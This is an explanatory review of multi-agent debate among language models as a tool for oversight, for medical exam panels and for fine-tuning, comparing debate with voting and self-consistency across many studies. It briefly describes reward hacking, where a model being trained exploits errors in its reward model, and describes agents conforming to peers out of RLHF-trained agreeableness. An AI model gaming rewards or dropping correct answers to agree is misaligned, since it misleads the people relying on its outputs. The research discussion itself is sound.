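# Multi-agent debate as a way to supervise and evaluate AI, from medical consultation to peer review and fine-tuning

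## What debate between AI agents is, and what it was meant to replace

In multi-agent debate, several AI agents work on the same question and respond to one another's answers. In some versions the agents discuss until they reach a joint answer; in others they argue before a judge, who decides. Researchers study such debates mainly to get more accurate answers from language models and to supervise models whose work people cannot easily check. The literature is young. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies, of which 14 appeared in 2023, 57 in 2024 and 70 in 2025, although the search ended in July of that year.

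A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. Motger and colleagues give the common definition of an agent as an autonomous system, built on a language model, that reasons, plans, remembers and uses tools to pursue a goal. In most debate experiments, an agent is just one run of a language model with its own instructions and its own record of the conversation. Three agents can therefore be three copies of one model, which differ only because the model picks its words partly at random, or because the experimenter told one copy to act as a cardiologist and another to act as a critic and look for faults in another agent's answer.

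### How human judgements train a model

After its first training, a model can continue a text fluently but often answers questions badly. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples or feedback to change how it responds. A widely used method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps.

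A model produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and a human labeller picks the best or ranks them all. Labellers need some qualifications even for everyday subjects. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) lists a suitable level of education and excellent English, along with detailed instructions.

The developers then use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score. In the standard version, if answer A scores a and answer B scores b, the predicted probability that a labeller prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b))). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The reward model can then score answers that no person has read.

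In the last step, developers train the original model against the reward model. The original model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the original model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model only approximates what people want, so the model being trained can learn to score well by exploiting errors in the reward instead of doing the task well. Researchers call this reward hacking. To limit it, developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

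Nearly all the human labour goes into the comparisons. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a set of reward models, fewer than 20 trained annotators produced some 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons a week for roughly nine months. Each comparison took between ten seconds and five minutes and cost between $0.10 and $0.70. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) also point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that developers typically collect human labels in advance, so as training goes on, the labels increasingly concern kinds of answers the model no longer gives.

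The work is hardest to staff where only an expert can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Exploring LLM-based Data Annotation Strategies for Medical Dialogue Preference Alignment* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that preference data for medical conversations still require experts, at considerable cost. A developer cannot easily write down the doctors' standards for cheaper annotators to apply, because what a doctor should ask next depends on the patient's condition, and general criteria such as fluency and safety miss most of that. Research has the same difficulty. A program can test whether code runs correctly, but no comparable test exists for the design of a scientific experiment. Elasky and colleagues name experiment design and creative writing among the areas where models lag behind.

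### The cheaper substitute

Developers can already save on human labellers through reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI model supplies the judgements and training otherwise works as before. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) credits the idea to Bai and colleagues, who in 2022 trained a reward model on AI judgements about which answer was less harmful and human judgements about which was more helpful. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that one comparison between summaries of Reddit posts cost $0.67 with a human labeller and $0.06 with a language model. The estimate left out annotator training and the higher price of experts, so the gap is probably wider in medicine.

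The main weakness of RLAIF is the quality of its labels. *HRLAIF* (2024) found that only about 56% of basic AI labels on mathematics problems were accurate, and that a multi-stage labelling procedure raised the figure to 80%. Basic labels were much better on open questions than on problems with a definite solution. These figures date from the era of GPT-3.5, and current models would do far better on the same problems, but an AI judge that does not know the answer still has little to go on except how the text reads. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work in which strong AI judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time but systematically favoured answers in a particular position on the list, longer answers, and their own output. A model in training can learn to exploit any of these biases. According to Dou and colleagues, the preferences of GPT-4, a leading model when they wrote, also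 differed markedly from those of physicians in medicine.

Debate could help catch errors that a lone AI judge would overlook. The judge sees an answer and perhaps its author's reasons for it. A second agent, assigned to examine the same answer, might find a counterexample or a missing fact, and this requires a few more model runs instead of an hour of a specialist's time.

### Two forms of debate

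The word "debate" covers quite different procedures. Motger and colleagues found no widely accepted definition. Some researchers require the agents to converge on a common answer, some do not, and others have a judge manage the exchange. Their review counts only discussions in which at least two agents can present opposing arguments over several rounds, so it excludes one-way feedback and models that review their own answers. Elasky and colleagues distinguish agents that discuss and vote from agents that argue before a judge, which is a more useful distinction for weighing the evidence.

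An invented case shows the difference. A patient who has taken a steady dose of the blood thinner warfarin for years starts a short course of the antibiotic co-trimoxazole for a urinary infection. Does anything else about the treatment need to change?

In discussion-style debate, the agents answer independently, read each other's answers, revise, and settle on a joint answer by vote or summary. Suppose three agents are asked about a patient on warfarin who has been prescribed a short course of an antibiotic. One answers that nothing needs to change because the course is short, and another also sees no problem. The third answers that the antibiotic strengthens the effect of warfarin, so the patient needs a blood test within a few days and perhaps a different antibiotic. Each agent then receives the other two answers and is asked to reconsider. The two that had missed the interaction recognise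 it and change their answers, and the joint advice is to arrange the test. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested this form of debate on tasks from arithmetic to chess. The procedure doesn't guarantee that the better-informed agent prevails, and an agent outnumbered two to one may drop a correct answer.

In judged debate, agents argue for or against an answer before a judge, who may be a human or a weaker model. Here one agent argues that the patient can carry on as before, because the warfarin dose has been stable for years and the antibiotic course will soon be over. Its opponent replies that keeping the same dose is dangerous because the antibiotic slows the breakdown of warfarin and so strengthens its effect, and adds that the package leaflet lists this interaction. The judge knows no pharmacology but checks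 the leaflet and decides for the opponent. Neither agent has to change its position, and the aim is not for them to agree.

The two kinds of debate also have different purposes. Discussion-style debate is mainly a way to get better answers from existing models, while judged debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, is meant for cases where the judge knows less than the agents. The worry behind judged debate, according to a Quanta Magazine article on experiments with it, is that efforts to give AI systems the same values and goals as their users rely on human feedback, which may soon be insufficient. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that let a weaker supervisor reliably supervise a more capable system.

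Even within one form of debate, experiments differ in how many agents take part, who reads whom, whether agents see full answers or summaries, how many rounds they get and how the debate ends. Motger and colleagues count roughly a dozen such design decisions and warn that comparisons between studies are unreliable when authors leave them unstated. In most designs, every agent reads every other agent's answer word for word, and the debate ends with a vote. The reviewers think this pattern spread by convention, without anyone systematically comparing it with the alternatives.

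### What a debate has to beat

When a debate between agents gives better answers than a single agent, the arguing may not be the reason, because the debate also uses more computation. There are simpler ways to use that extra computation.

The main alternative to discussion-style debate is the majority vote, in which several agents answer without seeing each other's work and the most common answer wins. When all the answers are samples from a single model, the method is called self-consistency. If a question has two possible answers, each agent is right 70% of the time, and the agents' errors are independent, then a vote among three is right in 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4% of cases, and a vote among nine in about 90%. Nine is the fair number for many comparisons, since three agents that answer once and revise twice produce nine answers. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes,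 so the real gain from voting is smaller than this, but debate still has to exceed it.

The warfarin case shows where debate could improve on a majority vote. Two of the three agents began with the wrong answer, so a vote would have returned it. A correct minority can win only if the agents exchange arguments. Any experiment should compare how often that happens with how often a correct majority gets talked out of its answer. Voting also requires answers that can be counted. Du and colleagues left the majority vote out of their tests on factual tasks, which included writing short biographies, because they found the individual responses hard to compare. Referees' reports on papers are also hard to put to a vote, so the natural alternative to debate there is a single report from a strong model.

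Judged debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one agent argues for an answer and nobody opposes it. In the example, the judge would hear only the agent that thinks the patient can carry on, would find its argument reasonable, and would probably never open the leaflet. If judges decide more accurately after a debate than after a consultancy, the opponent has helped.

How debate compares with consultancy depends largely on how the experimenter sets up the consultant. Some studies assigned the consultant an answer to defend, whether right or wrong. Elasky and colleagues object that this can make consultancy artificially weak, and debate look better by comparison, because the consultant may have to argue for an answer it would not have endorsed. In their own version, open consultancy, the consultant produces its own answer and defends it. They also test a condition in which the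 judge sees only the question and the proposed answer, without any arguments. This is close to how RLAIF already works, and debate would have to improve on it to be worth the extra computation.

### The three proposals

Researchers have suggested debate for several jobs that now depend on scarce experts. In medical consultation, debate follows the format of a hospital case conference. Agents in the roles of different specialists give separate opinions on a case and discuss them, and one agent writes up the advice they agree on. Researchers hope that one agent's objection will catch another's error before it reaches the patient.

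Another proposal is to use debate to give academic papers the kind of feedback that peer reviewers give. Several agents could read a manuscript, challenge one another's criticisms and pass on those that survive, so that the authors can improve the paper. At present, a small minority of scholars does much of the reviewing, and reviewers of the same paper often disagree. In *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?*, Havranek and Irsova (2026) built two such tools and tried them on economics meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies.

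The remaining proposal would automate part of fine-tuning, and it comes in two versions that match the two forms of debate. Du and colleagues suggested using the answers that debating agents settle on as additional training data for the model that produced them. The model would then learn to produce in a single answer what had taken several agents and several rounds. Elasky and colleagues treat judged debate as a source of rewards. A judge reads the exchange and labels the proposed answer correct or incorrect, and this label replaces the human comparison in RLHF or the lone AI judgement in RLAIF. Both versions risk teaching the model to repeat wrong answers that survive the debate.

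The first cases cover discussion-style debate, from the 2023 experiment to applications in medicine, grading, peer review and fine-tuning. The rest cover judged debate, from the 2018 proposal to reinforcement learning with an AI judge.

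## The 2023 experiment in which chatbots corrected each other's answers

Motger and colleagues count the 2023 paper by Du and colleagues at MIT and Google Brain among the first seminal papers on debate between language models. Its debate procedure works with any chatbot, and later experiments commonly use it as the standard form of discussion-style debate.

### How the agents debated

In the main tests, three copies of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, worked on the same question as separate agents. Each agent first received only the question and wrote out its reasoning and an answer. A program then pasted the other two agents' full responses into each agent's conversation and asked for an updated answer. On mathematics problems, the request began "Using the solutions from other agents as additional information", repeated the problem and asked for a single number in a fixed format.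 All the agents revised at the same time, so each reacted to what the others had written in the previous round. By the end they usually agreed. If agents still disagree, the usual rule is to take the most common answer.

The main tests ran for two rounds. In the paper's worked examples, the first round consists of the agents' independent answers, so over two rounds each of the three agents answered once and revised once, producing six answers in all. No agent was assigned to be a critic, and there was no judge.

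Agents agreed sooner when the experimenters told them to base their updates on the others' opinions, but debated longer and reached better answers when the experimenters called those opinions "additional advice". With larger groups, the experimenters had ChatGPT summarise the other agents' responses first, because the full texts no longer fitted into the prompt.

### The scores

The tasks included arithmetic such as 12+15\*21+0-3\*27, school mathematics word problems from GSM8K, short biographies of 524 well-known computer scientists, and multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, a large collection. Du and colleagues compared debate to a single agent, a single agent that reviewed its own answer, and, where answers were easy to count, a majority vote.

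| Task | One agent | One agent reviewing itself | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0% | 72.1% | 69.0% | 81.8% |
| School mathematics | 77.0% | 75.0% | 81.0% | 85.0% |
| Biographies | 66.0% | 68.3% | not tested | 73.8% |
| Examination questions | 63.9% | 57.7% | not tested | 71.1% |

Debate scored highest on every task, but the evidence that discussion was responsible is stronger for some tasks than for others. On arithmetic, debate beat the majority vote by almost 13 points, well beyond the reported margins of error. On school mathematics, it led by four points over 100 problems, with margins of about four points on each score, so the difference could be chance. The biography task had no majority vote for comparison, and ChatGPT itself graded the biographies against a list of known facts. False statements about things the list didn't cover did not lower a biography's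 score.

In one published debate transcript, two agents had to work out how many people John lost to if he arm-wrestled 20 people and beat 80% of them. One agent set up a muddled equation and answered 25, which is more people than John had faced. The other took 20% of 20 and answered 4. After reading this, the first agent also answered 4. In its explanation, it wrongly said the other agent had made a calculation error, then did the calculation itself and got the same result.

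Debate sometimes produced an answer that a vote could not have, because neither chatbot had given it beforehand. ChatGPT and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, had to work out how long a 200 GB download takes at 2 GB a minute if a 20-minute update interrupts it at 40% and it then has to start again. ChatGPT answered 120 minutes and Bard 100. After reading Bard's faulty solution, ChatGPT corrected its own and gave the right answer, 160. On a set of 20 school problems, which is too few to establish much, Bard alone solved 11, ChatGPT alone 14, and the two in debate 17.

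Debate can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. In another debate, the agents had to find the true size of an audience that Courtney reported as 48, an overstatement of 20%. One agent correctly solved 1.2x = 48 and got 40. The other subtracted 20% from 48 and got 38.4. The first agent then objected to the other's reasoning, but repeated the same mistaken subtraction and changed its answer to 38.4, so both agents were wrong after one exchange. Du and colleagues acknowledged that debates sometimes settled on wrong answers, which the agents then confidently affirmed. They also found the agents rather "agreeable", and suggested that training on human feedback might be the cause.

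### What a vote achieves without discussion

The scores in the table should be compared with what voting alone can achieve. In the earlier calculation, three independent agents who were each right 70% of the time reached a correct majority in 78.4% of cases without any discussion. The vote was two to one for the correct answer in 44.1% of all cases, and two wrong agents outvoted a correct one in 18.9%.

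There are therefore more than twice as many cases where discussion could overturn a correct two-to-one majority as cases where it could rescue a lone correct agent. If the agents abandon a correct majority one time in ten, they lose 4.4 points. To make up that loss, a lone correct agent has to prevail in about 23% of its cases.

*Think More or Read More?* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) uses a standard formula for how much shared mistakes weaken a vote. If ρ is the correlation between any two agents' errors, n agents are equivalent to n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, three agents are equivalent to 1.5 independent agents, and a thousand are equivalent to slightly less than two. Voting also amplifies whichever answer the agents are more likely to give, right or wrong. If three independent agents each have a 40% chance of answering a two-way question correctly, the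 majority is right 35.2% of the time, so on hard questions the vote does worse than one agent.

### Why exchange alone may add nothing

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the effect of having several agents from the effect of letting them talk. They compared five agents' vote before any debate with their vote after two, three or five rounds. They tested two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama 3.1-8B, on seven sets of questions.

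With Qwen, a single agent averaged 72.1%, two rounds of debate in Du's format averaged 73.8%, and the vote without debate averaged 76.9%. With Llama, the figures were 62.0%, 69.3% and 72.4%. Five rounds of debate scored lower than two with both models. Debate scored lower than the vote even though it used more computation, since two rounds of revision bring its total to 15 answers, compared with five for the vote.

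These averages somewhat overstate the vote's advantage. For Qwen, the whole gap comes from one arithmetic test, on which the vote scored 99% and debate 76%. On the other six tests, both methods averaged about 73%. For Llama, the vote still led by about 2.5 points when arithmetic was excluded. A smaller check with three GPT-4 agents found differences of about a point or less on most tests.

Choi and colleagues also found a possible reason why debate looked better in the 2023 results. A program has to find the final answer in an agent's free-form response, and it marks a correct answer as wrong if it can't find it. When they extracted Qwen's answers to school mathematics problems with the 2023 method, debate scored 75.3% and the vote 67.0%. When they had agents mark the final answer clearly, debate scored 88.7% and the vote 94.0%. Part of the original gain may therefore have come from better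 formatting, but Qwen is a different model from GPT-3.5, so the test doesn't show how large that part was.

To explain why debate adds so little, Choi and colleagues model an agent's belief as a set of counts. An agent that starts with seven counts for the right answer and three for the wrong one has a 7/10 chance of giving the right answer. (In the full model, the agent first draws a probability at random from a Dirichlet distribution defined by these counts, but the overall chance is the same.) After each round the agent adds one count for every answer it has seen, including its own.

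With three such agents, the expected number of right answers in a round is 3 × 0.7 = 2.1, so the expected belief afterwards is (7 + 2.1) / (10 + 3) = 0.7, the same as before. In any particular debate the belief will move. Three right answers raise it to 10/13, or 77%, and three wrong answers lower it to 7/13, or 54%. The movements cancel out on average, in this round and every later one. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale.

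A vote after the exchange doesn't help either. In this example it is right in 78.0% of cases, compared with 78.4% for a vote before the exchange, because the agents have all updated on the same three answers and tend to be wrong in the same cases.

The theorem holds if each agent's belief equals the average of its own belief and those of the agents whose answers it receives. Identical agents that all receive one another's answers meet this condition. Agents arranged in a line or a ring may not, although Choi and colleagues found that sparse arrangements behaved much the same in practice.

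The more questionable assumption is that agents count answers and ignore arguments. In the model, a wrong answer with a poor justification has exactly as much influence as a right answer with a good one. If real agents behave this way, exchanging answers can't raise the expected share of correct ones. But the hope behind debate is that sound arguments persuade more often than unsound ones, and the proof can't rule that out. In the experiments, the average accuracy of individual agents mostly changed little over five rounds. Qwen's accuracy, for example, rose from 82.3% to 83.4% on commonsense questions, but fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic, which is worse than the theorem predicts.

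The theorem need not apply if agents keep right answers more often than wrong ones during a debate. Choi and colleagues first tried an idealised version in which any agent that gave the correct answer kept it for the rest of the debate. Over five rounds, this raised Qwen's average from 70.8% to 82.9%. This version requires the answer key, so the result only indicates how much debate could improve.

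They then tried two rules that don't need an answer key. Under the first, an agent keeps its answer if it matches the previous round's majority. Under the second, an agent has a 30% chance of adopting the majority answer and otherwise answers again. Both rules raised the two-round average from 73.3% to about 76.3%, still slightly below the 76.9% that the plain vote reached with far fewer answers.

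### Larger comparisons in 2026

*M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable recent result for the 2023 procedure. It tested several forms of debate with nine models on 13 sets of questions, and compared a two-round debate among three agents with self-consistency, a majority vote over five sampled answers. On text questions, debate scored 0.5 to 1.3 points higher on average for four of the five models and 0.2 points lower for the fifth. On questions with images, it scored two to five points higher. Some of that lead came from a set of pathology images on which both voting and step-by-step reasoning generally did much worse than a direct answer.

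Debate used far more tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, to achieve these gains. Further rounds brought little benefit. Adding agents helped more, raising accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 53.4% with two agents to 56.6% with six. Li and colleagues attribute this to the larger pool of answers, which is also why a vote improves with size. A version that required one agent to contradict the other did badly. With Llama, it averaged 38.2% on text questions, while a single agent answering without debate scored 51.0%.

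Reading other agents' answers also leaves less room for reasoning when space is limited, and Nguyen and colleagues built their comparison around this tradeoff. They gave each agent a fixed window of tokens for both reading and reasoning. If the window holds 1,000 tokens and the question takes up 100, an agent working alone has 900 left for reasoning. An agent that must also read two 200-token messages has 500 left, and one that must read four has only 100.

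Nguyen and colleagues compared debate with self-consistency in 980 settings, using five open models, four reasoning tasks and various window and group sizes. Self-consistency matched or beat debate in 93% of the settings, while debate was significantly better in 0.5%. The difference was largest with small windows and almost disappeared with large ones. They also cite a study by Wunderlich and colleagues in which debate did better than self-consistency when each agent had its own allowance. The 93% figure is therefore strong evidence against debate when agents have little room to reason, but much weaker evidence otherwise.

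Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, tested whether agents benefit from reading one another's responses. Teams of ten identical agents answered each problem, revised their answers twice and then voted. In debating teams, each agent saw the answers and shortened reasoning of its nine peers. In a second set of teams, each agent saw only its own previous answer. In a third set, agents received reasoning about unrelated problems.

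The test used 1,017 school mathematics problems with the usual numbers replaced by large, awkward ones. A single Qwen agent that answered once scored 25.6%, and the debating teams scored 58.8%. Teams whose agents revised in isolation scored 61.0%, and teams whose agents read about unrelated problems scored 63.2%. Repeated answering and voting, rather than debate, accounted for the improvement over the single agent. Debate also used 3.4 times as many tokens as isolated revision.

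On 100 difficult examination questions, Qwen's debating teams scored 60.7% and its isolated teams 66.7%. With Llama, the differences were too small to be conclusive. A third model, Ministral, had the largest drop, from 48.3% with isolated revision to 20.7% with debate on the mathematics problems. This result deserves little weight because Bertalanič and Fortuna trace much of Ministral's poor performance to a limit of 350 tokens per response. Reading the other agents' reasoning made its responses longer, and many were cut off before reaching a usable answer.

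### Conformity

A common explanation for these disappointing results is that agents conform, dropping their own answers because the others have given different ones. Bertalanič and Fortuna link this to RLHF. People tend to prefer agreeable answers, so training on their preferences can teach a model to go along with views in its prompt. In Du's procedure, the other agents' answers arrive in the user's message, where an agreeable model would be most inclined to defer.

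On the examination questions, Qwen agents adopted the most common answer from the previous round 85.5% of the time. Peer pressure can't explain all of that, because copies of one model often agree anyway. After agents revised their answers in isolation, an average of 81.7% of a team already gave the same answer. Debate raised that figure to 90.1%, while accuracy was six points lower. When agents could see only two peers, they still adopted the most common answer 77.2% of the time.

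On the mathematics problems, debate improved Qwen's individual agents, but their team vote was worse than a vote among isolated agents. After reading their peers' answers, agents with a wrong answer corrected it 18.8% of the time, and agents with a right answer abandoned it only 6.9% of the time. As in the worked example above, agents that follow the same majority stop contributing independent answers, so the vote loses much of its value.

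Li and colleagues examined 100 failed debates by hand. In 65 of them, the agents reinforced one another's mistaken assumptions. In another 17, a correct answer came up during the debate, but the final step failed to select it.

All of this evidence on conformity comes from small or older models, and newer ones may conform less. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) put 50 opinion questions to groups of two or three agents, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Thinking Machines' Inkling. Before each reply, an agent received a friendly instruction to look for common ground, a hostile one to test the other position, or no instruction about tone. It also reported how much it agreed with the message it was answering and which option it now chose.

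The agents reported strong agreement with each other in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies under friendly instructions, depending on the group, and in 9.5% to 19.3% under hostile ones. However, between 92.2% and 96.6% of their final choices were the same as their initial ones. In one debate, on whether university matters more for boys than for girls, both agents rejected the claim from the start. One criticized two of the other's reasons, and the other conceded both points without changing its choice.

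Qian did not measure accuracy, and opinion questions have no correct answer for a good argument to reveal. Agents may be more willing to change their answers on factual questions. The agents in the study also agreed with most of what they heard, even without an instruction to be friendly, so they often had little to argue about. Still, the study shows that judging a debate by its transcript can be misleading, since agents can object at length and keep their original answers.

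### When exchange could be worthwhile

The usual reply to these findings is that debate should work better between different models than between copies of one, because different models might make different mistakes and correct each other's. The evidence for this is mixed. In tests by Li and colleagues on three sets of text questions, debates between different small models scored an average of 72.9%, while teams built from a single model ranged from 63.6% to the same 72.9%. Mixing models brought no gain over the best single-model team, but it protected against picking a bad model, which is useful to a developer who doesn't know in advance which model suits the task.

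Choi and colleagues extend the theorem to agents that have different beliefs and all read one another's answers. If every agent's counts add up to the same total, the group's average belief in the right answer still has no tendency to rise. Different agents help only if the better-founded answers carry more weight in the exchange.

One way to encourage this is to control what the agents read. *Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model as a filter to pass on the responses that disagree most with one another and with the majority, so that a lone dissenting answer isn't lost among near-identical ones. Agents also see the previous vote and a score for how uncertain each response was. Across six sets of questions and four small models, this version beat both ordinary debate and the majority vote on average, leading the vote by 1.1 to 5.9 points. Some of that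 lead may reflect extra computation, since the vote involved no rounds of revision, but the result suggests that standard debate wastes much of its potential by showing every agent every response.

Exchange is most useful when agents have different information. In the warfarin example, suppose only one of three agents has the package leaflet and is right 95% of the time, while the other two guess and are right half the time. A majority vote is right in 72.5% of cases, because the two guessers can outvote the informed agent. If that agent can quote the leaflet and the others recognise its relevance, the group can approach 95%. Copies of a model that have all read the same question have no such extra information to share.

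Assigning roles to copies of one model is a weaker substitute, since telling an agent to act as a doctor gives it no new facts about the patient. Du and colleagues still reported that scores on exam questions rose from 71.1% to 74.2% when the agents acted as a professor, a doctor and a mathematician. Choi and colleagues tried similar roles on 272 professional medicine questions. The agents scored 84.2% with two rounds of debate and 82.4% with a vote, a difference of five questions.

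## Panels of AI agents answering medical examination questions

Researchers usually test medical panels of AI agents on examination questions, because a program can mark the answers. The standard source is MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from the US Medical Licensing Examination. In one question, a three-month-old girl has a heart murmur and coughs and struggles for breath while feeding, and the panel must choose which of four abnormalities is associated with the likely cause. The panels imitate a hospital case conference, although in most of them the "specialists" are copies of a single model.

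### Imitating a case conference

In *MedAgents*, Tang, Zou and colleagues (2023) built one of the first such panels. A model reads the question and names five specialties relevant to the case and two relevant to the answer options. It then plays each specialist in turn. The first five specialists analyse the case separately, and the other two use those analyses to assess the options. The model condenses all of this into a report, and each specialist votes yes or no on it. Any specialist that votes no proposes a change, the model revises the report, and the specialists vote again, for up to five rounds. The model then picks an answer based on the final report. Even if every specialist approves the first draft, the process takes about 18 separate requests to the model.

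With GPT-4, the panel scored 83.7% on a sample of 300 MedQA questions. Self-consistency with five samples scored 74.5%, or 82.9% when the prompt also included five worked examples. The panel had no worked examples, so the fairer comparison is with the 74.5%, which the panel beat by a substantial nine points. Compared with the stronger version of self-consistency, the panel answered two or three more questions correctly.

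Tang and colleagues also added the stages one at a time, and most of the improvement came before the specialists reacted to one another's work as a group. On MedQA, a single agent reasoning step by step scored 55%. The specialists' analyses raised the score to 62%, the summary report to 65%, and the rounds of voting and revision to 67%. Another test showed that adding specialties to a panel does not guarantee better advice. The panel's score rose from 63.8% to 66.2% when the researchers removed the least relevant specialist, and fell to 60.5% when they removed the most relevant one.

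*MDAgents* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2024) tries to imitate how hospitals reserve case conferences for harder cases. A moderator agent rates each question as low, moderate or high in complexity. A single primary care agent answers low-complexity questions. For a moderate question, a recruiter agent assembles a team whose members choose whom to talk to and discuss the case until they agree. If they disagree, the moderator gives them feedback. A highly complex question passes through several teams in sequence, each of which writes a report for the next. The average time per question ranged from 15 seconds for the single agent to almost four minutes for the sequence of teams.

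MDAgents had the best score on seven of ten sets of medical questions, most of them answered with GPT-4. On MedQA it scored 88.7%, compared with 83.9% for self-consistency and 79.1% for MedAgents. It averaged 9.3 calls per question, while self-consistency used 6.0 and MedAgents 20.3. However, each test used only 50 questions, so its lead over self-consistency on MedQA was between two and three questions, about as large as the reported variation between runs.

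The moderator does seem to help. On text questions, the adaptive system scored 81.2%, compared with 64.2% when every question went to a single agent, 71.6% when they all went to one team, and 65.8% when they all went to the sequence of teams. Kim and colleagues had the system answer 25 questions ten times at each level, and estimated that the moderator picked the most successful level about 81% of the time. Letting the agents look up medical literature, which can give them new facts in a way that an assigned role cannot, raised average accuracy from 71.8% to 75.2%. Adding the moderator's feedback as well raised it to 80.3%.

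### How much depends on the settings

An early benchmark suggested that small changes to a debate's instructions could matter more than whether to use debate. *Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3.5 to compare debate with cheaper methods on seven sets of questions, three of them medical. The debate methods included the procedure of Du and colleagues, a flexible system called ChatEval, and Multi-Persona, in which an "angel" proposes an answer, a "devil" opposes it and a judge decides. The methods without debate included self-consistency and Medprompt, which combines worked examples, shuffled answer options and a vote.

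With typical settings, Medprompt scored 63% on MedQA, Du's debate 61%, self-consistency 60%, a single agent 59% and Multi-Persona 57%. Debate was expensive. On 500 questions about medical research abstracts, a single agent scored up to 75% for about $2, and Medprompt reached 77% for $7.50. Three-round ChatEval debates scored 72% to 74% for $10 to $12.

Smit and colleagues then added the instruction "you should agree with the other agents X% of the time". On 376 licensing questions, high values of X improved Multi-Persona by about 15 points and Du's debate by about five. Setting X to 90 moved Multi-Persona from the worst method tested on MedQA to the best. On a set of trick arithmetic questions, more disagreement helped instead.

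Smit and colleagues concluded that debate may not be inherently worse than other methods, only harder to tune. That is a fair reading, but an agent told to agree nine times out of ten offers little opposition. Forced disagreement made answers worse on ordinary medical questions, where the first answer was usually right, and the new instruction removed most of that disagreement. Later tests by Li and colleagues also found that forced disagreement did harm. The best setting carried over to GPT-4 but not to Mixtral, an open model, so a hospital could not assume that a published setting would work on its own system.

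### A panel that votes before and after it confers

A system that supports clinicians should indicate which of its answers a doctor needs to check. One simple rule is to accept an answer if the agents are unanimous and otherwise refer the question to a clinician, which researchers call deferral. This rule works only if unanimous answers are more reliable than contested ones. In *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is still true after the agents have consulted one another.

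The procedure is a simplified version of MedAgents that uses nine model calls. The first call names three specialist roles, and the next three produce separate analyses, each with an answer. The fifth summarises the analyses in a report of three to five sentences. In the next three calls, each agent reads the report and the opening of its own analysis, then keeps or changes its answer. The ninth call takes the three revised positions and gives the final answer. To see what the consultation changed, the experimenters recorded every vote before and after the agents read the report.

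The experiments used three open models (Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and two sizes of Meta's Llama) on 1,272 MedQA questions and 2,000 questions from VM14K, a Vietnamese medical benchmark. The main comparison was with self-consistency using five samples.

| Questions and model | Self-consistency | Majority of first votes | Final answer after consultation | Unanimous, before and after | AUROC of agreement, before and after |
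|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, Qwen3-32B | 86.3% | 84.1% | 83.3% | 81.2% → 96.8% | 69.2 → 54.3 |
| US, Llama-3.3-70B | 91.7% | 90.7% | 90.7% | 90.3% → 96.1% | 67.8 → 57.3 |
| US, Llama-3.1-8B | 71.5% | 66.5% | 67.1% | 55.8% → 83.7% | 66.9 → 57.2 |
| Vietnamese, Qwen3-32B | 71.9% | 70.5% | 71.1% | 72.3% → 94.9% | 65.4 → 53.6 |
| Vietnamese, Llama-3.3-70B | 69.3% | 69.3% | 69.4% | 79.4% → 90.8% | 62.5 → 55.0 |
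| Vietnamese, Llama-3.1-8B | 49.7% | 47.9% | 49.1% | 40.6% → 65.1% | 62.1 → 56.1 |

On accuracy alone, the consultation was a poor use of nine calls. On the US questions, it scored 0.9 to 4.4 points below self-consistency and within half a point of a single step-by-step answer from the same model. On the Vietnamese questions, it matched self-consistency but used about twice as many tokens. Some of the US gap may come from the sampling settings, since the self-consistency answers were sampled with more randomness than the panel's. But those settings can't explain why the final answer never beat a majority of the panel's own first votes by more than 1.2 points.

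The last column of the table gives the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which measures how well agreement separates wrong answers from right ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer from the panel had less agreement behind it than a randomly chosen right answer, with ties counting as half. The values are percentages, so 100 means perfect separation and 50 is no better than chance.

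Suppose a panel of three agents gets 80 questions right and 20 wrong. Before consulting, the agents are unanimous on 72 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones, and split two to one on the rest. If we pair each right answer with each wrong one, the wrong answer has less agreement in 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% of pairs and ties in 50%. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 45 + 25 = 70. Suppose that after consulting, the agents are unanimous on 78 of the right answers and 18 of the wrong ones. The wrong answer then has less agreement in only 9.75% of pairs and ties in 88%, so the AUROC drops to about 54. The panel still gets the same 20 questions wrong, but its votes now do little to identify them.

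Similarly, in the experiment, agreement became more common with every model on both sets of questions, while its AUROC fell from 62–69 to 54–57. The panels also unanimously chose wrong answers more often. With Qwen on the US questions, this rose from 8.2% to 15.0% of all questions.

### Two unanimous panels

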